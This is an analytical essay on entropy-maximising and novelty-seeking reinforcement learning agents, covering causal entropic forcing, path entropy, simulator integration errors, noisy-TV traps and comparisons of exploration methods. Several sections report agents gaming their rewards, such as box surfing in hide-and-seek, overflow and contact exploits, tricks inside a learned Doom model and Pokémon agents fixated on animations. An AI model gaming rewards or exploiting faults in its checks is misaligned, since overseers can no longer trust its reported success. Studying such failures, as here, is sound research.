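The derivation assumes that nothing interrupts the Gaussian steps, but the box has walls. Kappen accepts that the entropy could depend on the starting position if the walls absorbed every path that reached them, and the resulting behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. But he says the 2013 examples specify elastic collisions, and a path that bounces is a mirror image of one that carries on, with the same entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation gives probability zero to paths that leave the allowed region, but that condition alone doesn't determine whether those paths bounce or disappear.

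The mirror argument works only if the state includes momentum. A particle that has bounced moves in the opposite direction from one that reached the same place directly, so the two paths remain distinct. If a program records only position, the paths merge. For a particle that starts at the wall, merging them folds the bell curve in half and lowers the entropy of the first step by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A position-only program could therefore produce a force away from the wall where the full calculation gives none.

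If the absorbed paths are dropped from the sum, the time step determines whether an absorbing wall repels or attracts a particle. A particle that starts at the wall loses half its paths in the first step, which halves that step's contribution. With ν = 1 and a time step of one second, the contribution falls from 1.42 to 0.71 nats, so the wall repels the particle. With a step of 0.01 seconds, it rises from −0.88 to −0.44 nats, so the wall attracts the particle. The effect changes sign at a step of about 0.06 seconds, but this threshold has no physical meaning, because measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would move it.

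Kappen's remaining exception is a system with hidden variables, which the entropy calculation leaves out. The next values of the visible variables may then depend on their earlier values as well as their present ones, and the path entropy no longer splits into the simple sum above. Kappen thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. He notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not mention any need for hidden variables.

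### What the simulations may have measured

The 2013 simulations could only estimate path entropy from samples, and Wissner-Gross and Freer refer readers to a supplement for the details of their calculation. A programmer known as dyth, whose project is listed on Ecosyste.ms, tried to reproduce the particle in a box and cites the relevant pages of that supplement. Dyth's program generates random walks from the current state, estimates how densely their end points are packed, and uses those densities to choose a direction. The original program may differ.

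If the original also judged walks by their end points, Kappen's result would not apply to it. Consider two starting points with the same unit noise: an unstable one, where any deviation x grows at a rate equal to x, and a stable one, where it shrinks at that rate. They behave roughly like an upright pole and a hanging pole with heavy friction. After one second, the entropy of the end position is 2.00 nats from the unstable point and 1.00 from the stable one. The path entropy is the same for both, because the unstable point's end positions vary more but leave less uncertainty about how the system reached them. An agent that maximised end-point entropy would prefer the unstable point, and refining the time step would not remove that preference.

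With the noise used in the 2013 paper, friction cancels the particle's previous momentum at each random draw, so a smaller ε, which makes draws more frequent, makes the walk cover less ground. The paper's equations give a typical distance in free space of √(kTᵣτε/m), where kTᵣ is the thermal energy of the noise, τ is the horizon and m is the mass. With kTᵣ/m = 1 and a horizon of 10 seconds, this is 1 metre for ε = 0.1 and 10 centimetres for ε = 0.001. In a box two metres wide, walks from the centre would often reach a wall with the larger ε and almost never with the smaller one. An estimator that responds to walls could therefore lose its effect if the programmer reduced ε without raising the noise temperature.

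The two independent reproductions are largely inconclusive, and neither tests the pole or the two puzzles. The README for dyth's project says the code "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably" and that the particle moves against the expected direction, which its author attributes to a programming error. The anonymous and undated *Notes On Entropic Forcing* describes a repaired third-party program that steers away from crowded end points, and reports that the particle settles near the centre of the box.

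Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply to Kappen. His derivation holds for exact path entropy with constant noise and elastic walls, so exact path entropy cannot explain the reported behaviour of the particle or the pole. It is unclear what does. An end-point estimate, the treatment of walls or an error in the program might be responsible, but nobody has shown that the 2013 results are a numerical artefact. Running the original program with several values of ε, while adjusting the noise so that the walks cover the same distance, would narrow down the possible causes.

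### Later versions of the idea

Researchers still use the 2013 definition. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) restates it as the basis for agents that predict their own futures, then studies simpler agents that do not. Other researchers have changed the quantity, often in ways that avoid Kappen's objection.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* assigns equal probability to all available future paths. Suppose an agent in a corridor of five cells must move to a neighbouring cell at each step. It has four possible two-step paths from the middle cell, three from each cell next to the middle and two from each end. The path entropies are ln 4, ln 3 and ln 2, so the middle has the highest. With three steps to go, an agent in the second cell would move towards the middle two times out of three, because four of its six paths begin that way. This effect comes from the ends of the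 corridor, which really do reduce the number of paths.

Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, keep the path integral as their definition but compute something simpler. Each agent samples random walks, and the program scores each walk by its radius of gyration, the typical distance of its positions from their mean. Walks that run into an obstacle are more compact and score lower. The force is the average of the walks' first pushes, weighted by the logarithm of their scores. Recording a walk twice as often barely changes its radius, so this score doesn't diverge as the recording interval shrinks.

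In simulations with 800 agents, Hornischer and colleagues found that the agents stayed scattered when their walks were short. As the walks grew longer, the agents formed chains, then a labyrinth, then a pattern of cells. A later paper, *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2019), explains the chains as a way for agents to gain open space on either side. These results show that a force based on sampled walks can organise a group, but we can learn little from them about exact path entropy because the program doesn't measure it.

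*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023) computes, for each possible next action, the entropy of the states on all the imagined paths that follow it. Because the states are pooled across paths, two actions can have different entropies even if every path has the same number of random steps. The simulated agents moved in ordered, dense groups resembling flocks of birds, or in looser, rotating groups resembling fish or insects.

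*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) treats a "kicked" variant of causal entropic forcing as a special case of empowerment. The agent gives the system a random kick at the start, and the program measures the mutual information between the kick and what follows. Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, so the terms that diverge with the time step cancel. In the example above, a kick of unit variance carries 0.60 nats of information about the end position at the unstable point and 0.14 at the stable one. The paper also reports that a controller based on empowerment balances an inverted pendulum without a task reward. This makes the behaviour in the 2013 pole result more plausible, but doesn't show that path entropy produced it.

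### The maximum occupancy principle

In the four-room arena with food, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used a path-entropy objective they call the *maximum occupancy principle*. The agent chooses its action probabilities at each step, whereas the 2013 force depends on noise that the agent does not choose. With discrete actions, the entropies are ordinary Shannon entropies, which cannot be negative, and discounting keeps their sum finite. The objective is therefore well defined without shrinking the time step to zero.

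The path-entropy effect comes from states that end or restrict action. Suppose an agent has four actions, one of which leads to a dead end worth zero while the other three return it to the same choice. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, always picking evenly among the three safe actions is worth ln 3/(1 − 0.9) = 10.99 nats. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the state it leads to. The agent therefore takes the dead-end action about once in 59,000 choices.

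If nothing is fatal and every state offers four actions, every state has the same value and the agent acts at random, much as in Kappen's argument. An agent in a bare room will avoid the walls if the program excludes blocked moves from the available actions, but it will be indifferent to them if the program counts a blocked move as an action that leaves it in place.

The time step still affects the scale of the entropy values. If a designer makes decisions ten times as frequent and adjusts the discount to match, the value of always having four actions rises from 13.9 to 132 nats, while the value of the dead end stays at zero. The agent still prefers to survive, and the designer can restore the original balance between entropy and a task reward by reducing α.

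Continuous actions are riskier, because differential entropy can be negative. If an action can be any number in an interval 0.1 units wide, its entropy is at most ln 0.1 = −2.30 nats per step. With γ = 0.9, surviving forever is worth at most −23 nats. An agent that can end the run for a value of zero should therefore do so immediately. If the action is measured in units a hundred times smaller, the same interval is 10 units wide, surviving forever is worth up to 23 nats, and the agent should stay alive.

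## How simulator errors supply false variety

Path entropy can diverge as the time step shrinks, even if the simulator computes motion perfectly. Real simulators also make small errors in the motion, which usually shrink with the time step. At the step sizes people use, these errors can still give a simulated body positions and speeds that the real body would never reach, and an entropy reward counts those states as variety.

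### Where a physics simulator goes wrong

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every body. At each time step it adds up the forces, works out the accelerations and updates the velocities and positions. It also checks which bodies are touching or overlapping and pushes them apart. Errors can enter at each of these stages.

Integration errors come from holding forces and speeds constant during a step. A real spring pulls less as it returns to its resting length, but a simulated one pulls with the same force until the next step.

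Contact errors arise because bodies can overlap between collision checks. A foot falling at 2 metres per second moves 2 centimetres in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it may be 1 centimetre below the floor before the program detects the contact. Many simulators then push it out with a spring-like force. If the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, pushing the foot out from that depth gives it ½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5 joules. The foot met no resistance on its way into the floor, so the simulator has added this energy, which is enough to lift a 100-gram foot by half a metre.

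*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes soft robots that evolved to move by exploiting this kind of corrective push. Their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which lengthened the time step and let the lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed them back out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the program chose the time step.

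Rounding errors are usually far smaller. In a program that stores 16 significant digits, the rounding error in one step is negligible compared with an integration error of 1%. The exception is overflow, which happens when a number is too large for its storage. In another case from the same collection, evolution was supposed to produce a gentle way of braking aircraft on a carrier. It produced solutions that exploited the fact that an enormous force could overflow and be recorded as zero, which earned a perfect score for low stress on the pilot. In both cases evolution selected for success at a task, not entropy.

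### A spring that gains energy

A mass on a frictionless spring shows how an integration error becomes entropy. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity and ω its rate of oscillation in radians per second. The true acceleration is −ω²x, and the energy per unit mass, ½(v² + ω²x²), is constant.

The explicit Euler method computes both updates from the old values:

x′ = x + v dt

v′ = v − ω²x dt

With ω = 10 and dt = 0.01, a mass released from rest at 1 centimetre is still there after one step, because its old velocity was zero, but it now has a velocity of −1 centimetre per second. The spring has kept all its stored energy and the mass has gained kinetic energy, so the total has risen by 1%.

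The same happens at every point of the cycle. Substituting the updates into twice the energy gives

v′² + ω²x′² = (v − ω²x dt)² + ω²(x + v dt)² = (1 + (ω dt)²)(v² + ω²x²)

because the terms containing xv cancel. Each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds, the energy has grown about 21,000-fold. The width of the swing grows with the square root of the energy, so the 1-centimetre oscillation is now about 1.45 metres.

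The possible starting states form a cloud in the plane of position and velocity. Each linear update multiplies the cloud's area by the determinant of the update matrix, 1 × 1 − dt × (−ω²dt) = 1 + (ω dt)², the same factor as for the energy. Spreading the same probability over a larger area raises the differential entropy by ln 1.01 = 0.00995 nats per step, or 9.95 nats after 1,000 steps. The true motion preserves the cloud's area, so it adds no entropy.

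The result depends on the method of integration. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. Its determinant is (1 − ω²dt²) + ω²dt² = 1. Fully implicit Euler uses the new values in both updates, and its determinant is 1/(1 + (ω dt)²). Over the same ten seconds:

| Method | Time step (s) | Energy | Added entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 0.01 | grows 21,000-fold | 9.95 |
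| Explicit Euler | 0.001 | grows 2.7-fold | 1.00 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.01 | wobbles by about 5% | 0 |
| Fully implicit Euler | 0.01 | shrinks 21,000-fold | −9.95 |

Simulator errors can therefore remove real variety as well as add false variety. If friction slows the mass at a rate of c per second, the true entropy falls by c nats per second, and the determinant for explicit Euler becomes 1 − c dt + (ω dt)². With c = 1 and the original time step, friction and the error cancel exactly. The true entropy would fall by 10 nats in 10 seconds, but the simulated mass swings forever and its entropy stays constant, so the error can look harmless.

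An integration error that adds motion directly raises a reward for the spread of positions and velocities, but it raises a task reward only if the extra motion helps with the task. In the frictionless example, an agent that sets the spring swinging from varied starting states gains 9.95 nats, as much as it would gain by visiting 21,000 rooms equally often instead of staying in one. If it can choose a stiffer spring with ω = 20, the gain rises to 39.2 nats, so trial and error would push the agent towards the fastest vibration available.

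Those figures are for the final state of the run. State-visitation entropy pools the states from all steps, which can reduce the gain to as little as about 5 nats. Limits on joint angles and speeds would also cap the gain.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known exploits of a physics engine come from agents trained on a task reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. After a head start, the hiders received +1 per step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents could grab, move and lock boxes and ramps in the arena, but the reward did not depend on these objects.

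After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena during their head start. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter.

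This "box surfing" works because an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body even when it is not touching the ground, so an agent that grips the box beneath it moves the box too. A person standing on a real box would have nothing to push against. The fault is in how the designers defined movement, so a smaller time step would not remove it.

Another exploit depended on contact between a ramp and a wall. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, quotes the hide-and-seek team on how hiders got rid of ramps. The hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, and it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

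Both tricks helped a team to win, but surfing would be more valuable to an entropy-maximiser because it lets an agent reach new places, while a ramp lost behind a wall stays where it is. Inside an 18-metre square divided into one-metre cells, a ramp's position can contribute up to ln 324 = 5.78 nats. A ramp stuck outside contributes nothing from then on. The hole in the wall would help only if the agent could follow the ramp and keep moving it. If the accessible square were then three times as wide, the maximum would rise to ln 2,916 = 7.98 nats.

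### The Open Ant

Simulator faults are easier to confirm when there is a real machine to compare with. For *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues built a small four-legged robot and a MuJoCo simulation of it. The reward measured progress in a required direction. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the feet rapidly, which moved the simulated robot forward. The same motion did not move the real robot forward.

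Lupu and colleagues then checked the simulator by sending rapidly alternating commands to the simulated motors and watching whether the robot slid across the floor. They adjusted two MuJoCo settings, which control the softness and damping of contacts, until the sliding stopped. The check needs no trained policy, and it tests the kind of motion that a reward for varied joint speeds would encourage. SimuGuard is a related audit for contact errors.

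Less obvious errors remained. The team trained thousands of policies in simulation with Soft Actor-Critic and its action-entropy bonus, then tested about ten of them on the robot for ten minutes each. These policies had reached 13 to 23 centimetres per second in simulation. All of them walked in the right direction on the robot, but the best in simulation was only sixth best there.

This is one of the few cases here in which the agents received any reward for entropy, but it is weak evidence about whether that reward encourages exploits. Lupu and colleagues do not name the algorithm behind the early jittering policies, and they did not compare agents with and without the entropy reward. Ordinary modelling errors can also change a ranking without any policy exploiting them. For example, the simulation left out a one-step delay that Lupu and colleagues had observed in the cheaper version's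 motors.

Training on the robot itself avoids simulator errors. Lupu and colleagues also trained this way, and the robot learned to walk in about an hour. Unintended shortcuts can still arise in hardware. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used evolution to configure a real circuit meant to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The circuit scored well by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

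### A learned simulator

Some agents train inside a *world model*, a neural network trained to imitate the environment. Its errors come from gaps in the training data and from the network's limited ability to represent that data, not from the size of the time step.

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber built such a model of a scene from the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play, then trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then trained entirely inside this model. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, so it was again a task-reward agent.

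In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could read the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They add that such policies usually lead to states unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable.

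Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
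| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn and its score was not really the result of an exploit. With more randomness, the model produced fireballs again, and tricks that relied on its exact predictions became less dependable. Too much randomness made the imagined game so hard that the score in the real game fell again.

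An entropy-maximising agent would probably do worse in such a model, because it seeks out unfamiliar states, where the model has the least data. The remedy might also backfire, since the extra randomness makes the predicted states more varied, and a state-entropy reward would rise with that variety.

### Evidence from agents that seek variety

There does not seem to be a well-documented case of a skill-discovery agent, or an agent trained purely on entropy, exploiting an integration or contact error, though a few experiments come close.

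Baker and colleagues trained agents with intrinsic rewards in the hide-and-seek simulator. Some earned a count-based reward. These agents moved around and pushed boxes a great deal when the counts covered only box positions, but moved the boxes much less when the counts also covered rotation and velocity, or everything the agents could observe. OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that these agents moved objects in a "seemingly undirected fashion".

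Neither account mentions a physics exploit by the count-based agents, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding one because it measured how far agents and boxes moved, and distance alone cannot distinguish a box carried across a room from one forced through a wall. The drop in box movement fits the earlier point that extra coordinates let an agent earn its reward without going anywhere new.

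Dharna and colleagues describe another borderline case, a two-legged simulated robot trained by Batra and colleagues. The algorithm collected as many different gaits as it could, classified by how long each foot touched the ground. The researchers removed the usual rule that ends a run when the robot falls, and expected that no gait could keep both feet off the ground. But the robot fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. This was the kind of new behaviour the algorithm was built to find. It may be physically possible, so it is clearer evidence of a mistaken assumption about the task than of a simulator error.

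*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case with a robot arm. A search algorithm was collecting ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible, and the researchers had disabled the gripper so it could not open. The algorithm found that hitting the box in the right way forced the gripper's fingers apart, which let the arm carry the box to many places. The account gives no indication that the simulated physics was wrong.

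Cases may be scarce partly because people are less likely to notice exploits by these agents. The Open Ant policies were obviously at fault because the real robot didn't go anywhere. If an entropy-maximising robot jitters its feet in simulation, a researcher may take it for exploration and never test it on hardware. These agents may also exploit some faults less. The ramp trick needs a precise angle, and the hiders had a strong reason to repeat it once it worked. An agent that spreads its behaviour evenly would have less reason to repeat any one trick, but it could still exploit faults such as the spring, where almost any fast motion brings a gain.

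### Finding faults on purpose

An agent that exploits a fault is useful to people who test games and simulators. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes testing with such agents at the games company Electronic Arts. The agents earned a reward for moving towards a goal and an equal penalty for moving away. In one small test map, the designers had left a wall without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes a wall solid. A conventional scripted agent followed its prepared routes and never found the fault, but the learning agent discovered that it could walk through the wall and used it as a shortcut.

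Another map had five places where a player would get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues plotted where the agents were when their time ran out, and the plot revealed all five. They regard it as an advantage for this work that the agents needed no knowledge of how people were supposed to play. The tests were easy to judge, however, because the researchers had chosen the faults and knew what to look for.

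Bergdahl and colleagues' results also suggest a use for entropy-maximising agents. Early in training, the task-reward agents covered the first map fairly evenly. Once trained, they kept to a nearly optimal route and would have missed faults elsewhere. Bergdahl and colleagues say that good testing should visit every reachable state, which is close to the goal of maximising state-visitation entropy. An agent trained on that objective might keep covering the map throughout training, although they did not test one.

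*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* argues that exploits can speed up research by exposing hidden faults. The aircraft overflow helped inspire later work on using evolution to test software. The soft-robot team fixed its simulator and got more realistic movement.

This depends on someone recognising that the behaviour is impossible and being willing to keep fixing the simulator. In one project from the same collection, physicists asked an evolutionary algorithm for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put every atom at the same point in space. After they corrected their energy model, the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

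## Randomness the agent does not control, and rewards for influence

An entropy reward gives an agent full credit for variety from chance events, such as a shuffled pack of cards or a screen of static, even though the agent cannot influence the outcome. Some designers therefore reward only the variety that the agent causes. This filters out much of the noise, but an agent can often earn such a reward while doing very little.

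### Variety from actions and variety from chance

Let A be the agent's actions over some period and S the state it reaches at the end. Rearranging the formula for mutual information that Aubret and colleagues use gives

H(S) = I(A;S) + H(S|A)

The term I(A;S) is the variety that the actions determine. H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the actions. If the agent always starts in the same state, this uncertainty comes entirely from chance.

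Suppose an agent in a lift presses the buttons for four floors equally often. The entropies of the floor it reaches, in nats, are:

| How the lift behaves | Total | From actions | From chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the chosen floor | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Obeys 80% of the time, otherwise picks any of the four floors at random | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Always picks a floor at random | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

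All three lifts give the same reward for state-visitation entropy, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that works. If the broken lift served ten floors instead of four, its random arrivals would have an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats, and the agent would get more reward from riding it than from riding a working lift with four floors.

Tests in deterministic environments cannot reveal this preference, because the chance term is zero there. For example, the method of Adamczyk and colleagues assumes deterministic dynamics, and they tested it only on deterministic grid worlds.

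### The noisy-TV problem

The standard example is a maze containing a television that shows random static. An agent that seeks variety finds the television, stops in front of it and never explores the rest of the maze. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

An agent can gain far more entropy from watching a random screen than from exploring a maze. A screen of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white at random, has an entropy of 100 ln 2 = 69.3 nats, while visiting every cell of a million-cell maze equally often gives only 13.8 nats. A count-based reward has the same problem. The screen can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice, and each picture earns the full reward for a first visit.

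Rewards for surprise have the same weakness. A common version is −ln q, where q is the probability that the agent's forecast gave to what it then observed. If the forecast probabilities are correct, the average reward is the entropy of the forecast. An agent that correctly forecasts each pixel of the static as a coin toss still receives 69.3 nats per step by watching it.

In a harder version, the agent triggers the noise itself. Suppose the screen is blank until the agent presses a button, which brings up one of 100 pictures at random for one step. If the agent presses with probability p, the entropy of the screen is

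H = h(p) + p ln 100

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The first term is the agent's influence, since the screen shows whether it pressed the button. The second is chance. The total is highest when the agent presses 100 times out of 101, which gives 4.62 nats, of which 0.06 come from the agent's choice and 4.56 from chance. An agent that maximised only its influence would press half the time, for 0.69 nats.

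A designer could remove an ordinary television from the reward with a simple filter that ignores anything changing independently of the agent's actions. The filter doesn't remove this version, because the picture changes only when the agent presses the button.

### Exact optima that choose noise

In the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, the agent begins in a start state and has two actions. The informative action leads to one of the other two states, and an unknown fact about the environment determines which one. The random action leads to either of those states with equal probability, regardless of that fact. After leaving the start state, the agent can never move again.

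State-visitation entropy here uses a discount, which gives the state at step t a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the start state has a weight of 0.1 and the state that follows has the remaining 0.9. If the agent takes the informative action, it always reaches the same state, and the entropy is

−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.33 nats

If it takes the random action, the 0.9 splits evenly between two states across runs:

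−0.1 ln 0.1 − 2 × 0.45 ln 0.45 = 0.95 nats

The difference of 0.62 nats is 0.9 ln 2, and all of it comes from chance. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, since an agent that takes the informative action half the time gets 0.83, so every policy that maximises the entropy always takes the random action. The agent then stays in one state for ever and learns nothing about the unknown fact.

The example shows that the objective can favour an uninformative coin toss over the only informative action. It doesn't show that entropy maximisation makes agents stop moving, because the agent would have been stuck after the informative action too. The result also concerns a single run of the finished policy. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm restarts the environment many times during training, and the data from those runs might well include the informative action.

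Path entropy gives a milder result in the five-state environment, where the agent either reads the unknown fact or takes an action that leads at random to one of two states. If the agent reads with probability p, and the entropies of its choice and of the next state are weighted equally, the path entropy is h(p) + (1 − p) ln 2. The maximum is ln 3 = 1.10 nats at p = 1/3, which makes the three possible outcomes equally likely in any given world. Without the next-state term, the agent would read half the time.

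A third environment tests rewards for surprise. In it, an alarm may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent starts by choosing one of two modes and cannot switch later. In inspection mode, the agent learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display is switched off. In play mode, the display stays on, and each time the agent presses a button it shows a digit determined by the button and a random colour. The agent hears the alarm in either mode if it rings.

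Viteri and colleagues prove that for every discount below 1, every policy that maximises the surprise reward skips inspection. The agent receives one bit (0.69 nats) of reward from the random colour each time the display updates, even though it knows exactly how the colours are generated. A count-based reward has the same effect in any run of at least 64 steps. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2013 that related rewards attract agents to noise. The newer proof covers every optimal policy in one fixed environment, so making the agent more patient or training it better would not remove its preference for skipping inspection.

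### Flowers and waves in *Pokémon Red*

The same thing happened when the programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. The game is a long journey with few rewards along the way, so Whidden added a reward for novelty. He told Dharna and colleagues that the program kept an index of shrunken screen images and compared each new screen with its nearest neighbours in the index. If none was within a set distance, the agent earned a reward and the program added the new screen to the index.

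At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors. It then stayed in one part of the starting town, which had animated water, animated flowers and characters walking about. Their movements kept producing screens that were not in the index. A scene with five moving elements, each with four possible positions, can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different screens while the agent stands still. The agent could therefore earn rewards more easily by standing there than by travelling to the next town.

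Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold, so a screen had to differ more from earlier ones to count as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. Whidden's program rewarded novelty without estimating entropy, but a nearest-neighbour entropy reward could be exploited in the same way, since it also rewards distance between screens.

The fix worked because the animations changed the screen less than a new place did. If a television filled the agent's view, no threshold would separate its noise from the change caused by reaching a new place. A high threshold can also hide small changes that matter. In *Pokémon Red*, the agent has to learn to cut down a small tree that blocks an important path, but removing it changes only a small part of the screen, so it might earn no novelty reward.

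Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required a reward for novelty combined with random animation and an agent that sees raw pixels. An agent that received only a list of the objects on screen would not detect the flowers moving. They warn, though, that the agent might then look for ways to produce novelty in the list.

### How recent methods cope with noise

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test, in *CIG*. They gave seven exploration methods the same learned world model and training procedure, so that only the intrinsic reward differed. The agents received no task reward, but the researchers counted how often each one happened to complete the task anyway in three grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys.

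They then added noise that the agent could trigger. In two of the grid worlds, the floor in the agent's view took on new random colours whenever the agent used the "drop" action, which was of no use in the task. In the third, the same action changed the colour of an orb. With five runs per method and task, the results were:

| Method | What earns a reward | Successes with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIG | Disagreement among five predictors, less what earlier steps already cover | Continued on all three tasks, most of any method |
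| Plan2Explore | Disagreement among five predictors | Continued on all three tasks |
| APT | Distance to the nearest neighbours | Near zero |
| RND | Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network | Near zero |
| ICM | Error in predicting features of the next state that relate to the agent's actions | Near zero |
| E3B | Novelty within the current run | Near zero |
| E3B × Plan2Explore | The product of the two rewards | Near zero |

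APT is Liu and Abbeel's nearest-neighbour entropy method, so this is a direct test of an entropy-maximising agent. In the hardest of the three grid worlds, APT had roughly twice as many successes as Joseph and colleagues' method, CIG, when there was no noise. With noise, APT's successes fell to almost zero. The task and the code were otherwise the same, so the noise must have caused the drop.

What the agent did instead is less clear. Joseph and colleagues also measured the entropy of the grid cells each agent visited, and APT still had the highest value on this task, about 2.75. If that figure is in nats, it is equivalent to an even spread over about 16 cells. They say the extra coverage was of distractor states. But changing the floor's colour does not move the agent to another cell, so the colours cannot have produced this entropy directly. The agent must have moved around a good deal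 without handling the keys, boxes and doors in the right order, and the entropy of its positions does not measure whether it followed that order.

The effect of noise also varied between tasks. Joseph and colleagues ran a noisy version of a maze in which a simulated four-legged robot could change the colours of the walls. APT covered little of this maze, but it had also covered little of the normal one, so its low coverage can't be attributed to noise. ICM provides better evidence of an effect, because it did reasonably well in the normal maze and stalled in the noisy one. In a puzzle with nine buttons and 512 configurations, pressing the centre button changed the robot's appearance. APT lost only a moderate amount of coverage there, perhaps because the button that produced the noise also changed the puzzle.

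Even without noise, APT needed about ten times as many button changes as CIG to discover a similar number of configurations. Many of its presses led back to configurations it had already seen.

The two methods that still worked in the grid worlds both use disagreement. Five networks learn to predict the next state from the same data, and the agent gets more reward where their predictions differ more. For a fair coin recorded as 0 or 1, each network should eventually predict 0.5. Their disagreement is then zero, while the squared prediction error is 0.25 on every toss. Joseph and colleagues conclude that these methods are immune to the distractor "by construction", but that seems too strong, since Plan2Explore lost coverage in the noisy robot maze. The networks' predictions converge only after enough training on the noise, and an agent can keep producing unfamiliar colour combinations for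 a long time.

CIG corrects for repetition, so if two steps in an imagined run would resolve the same disagreement, the second earns little reward. CIG did better than Plan2Explore on every noisy grid world and kept nearly all its coverage in the noisy robot maze. Its developers ran these tests themselves, using imagined runs of only 15 steps.

An earlier test was less favourable to disagreement. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, built a three-dimensional maze in which the agent carries the television and can watch white noise at any time. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finding a red box. An agent with no intrinsic reward averaged 0.85, and a disagreement-based agent did not beat it.

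The only bonus that did was Le and colleagues' own, which reached 0.9 over five runs. Their program stores RND's prediction errors in a memory network and rewards the agent for errors that the network cannot reproduce. A new burst of static gives a large prediction error, but the network can learn to copy random errors through to its output, so the reward stays low. The memory improved RND's score by about 25%. Still, a gain from 0.85 to 0.9 is small, and an agent with no bonus could get most of the available reward in this maze.

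### Rewarding what the agent learns

Disagreement is a stand-in for *information gain*, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. Static brings no information gain once the agent knows it is static. In the alarm environment, Viteri and colleagues show that a reward for information gain makes the agent choose to inspect at every discount below 1. If future rewards count as much as present ones, the preference disappears because every policy earns two bits in total. Even an agent that skips inspection gradually becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring.

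The exact form of the reward affects what the agent chooses to learn. In another of their environments, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while the other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. With γ = 0.9, the first action earns 4 bits of information gain and the second earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the agent chooses the first and learns all four bits. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities the agent gives to the 16 possibilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 2.71, so the agent chooses the second and never learns the fourth bit.

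Calculating exact information gain also requires a list of possible environments and a probability for each, which a designer rarely has. Joseph and colleagues use the five networks as a substitute, and an agent may exploit differences between the resulting estimate and the exact information gain.

### Rewarding influence

Another way to exclude noise is to drop H(S|A) and reward only I(A;S). *Empowerment* is the best-known reward of this kind. Its value in state s is

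E(s) = max I(A;S′)

Here S′ is the later observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions of actions from state s. In the remote control example, empowerment is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats whether the television has 100 pictures or a million, because the agent can control only whether the screen is blank.

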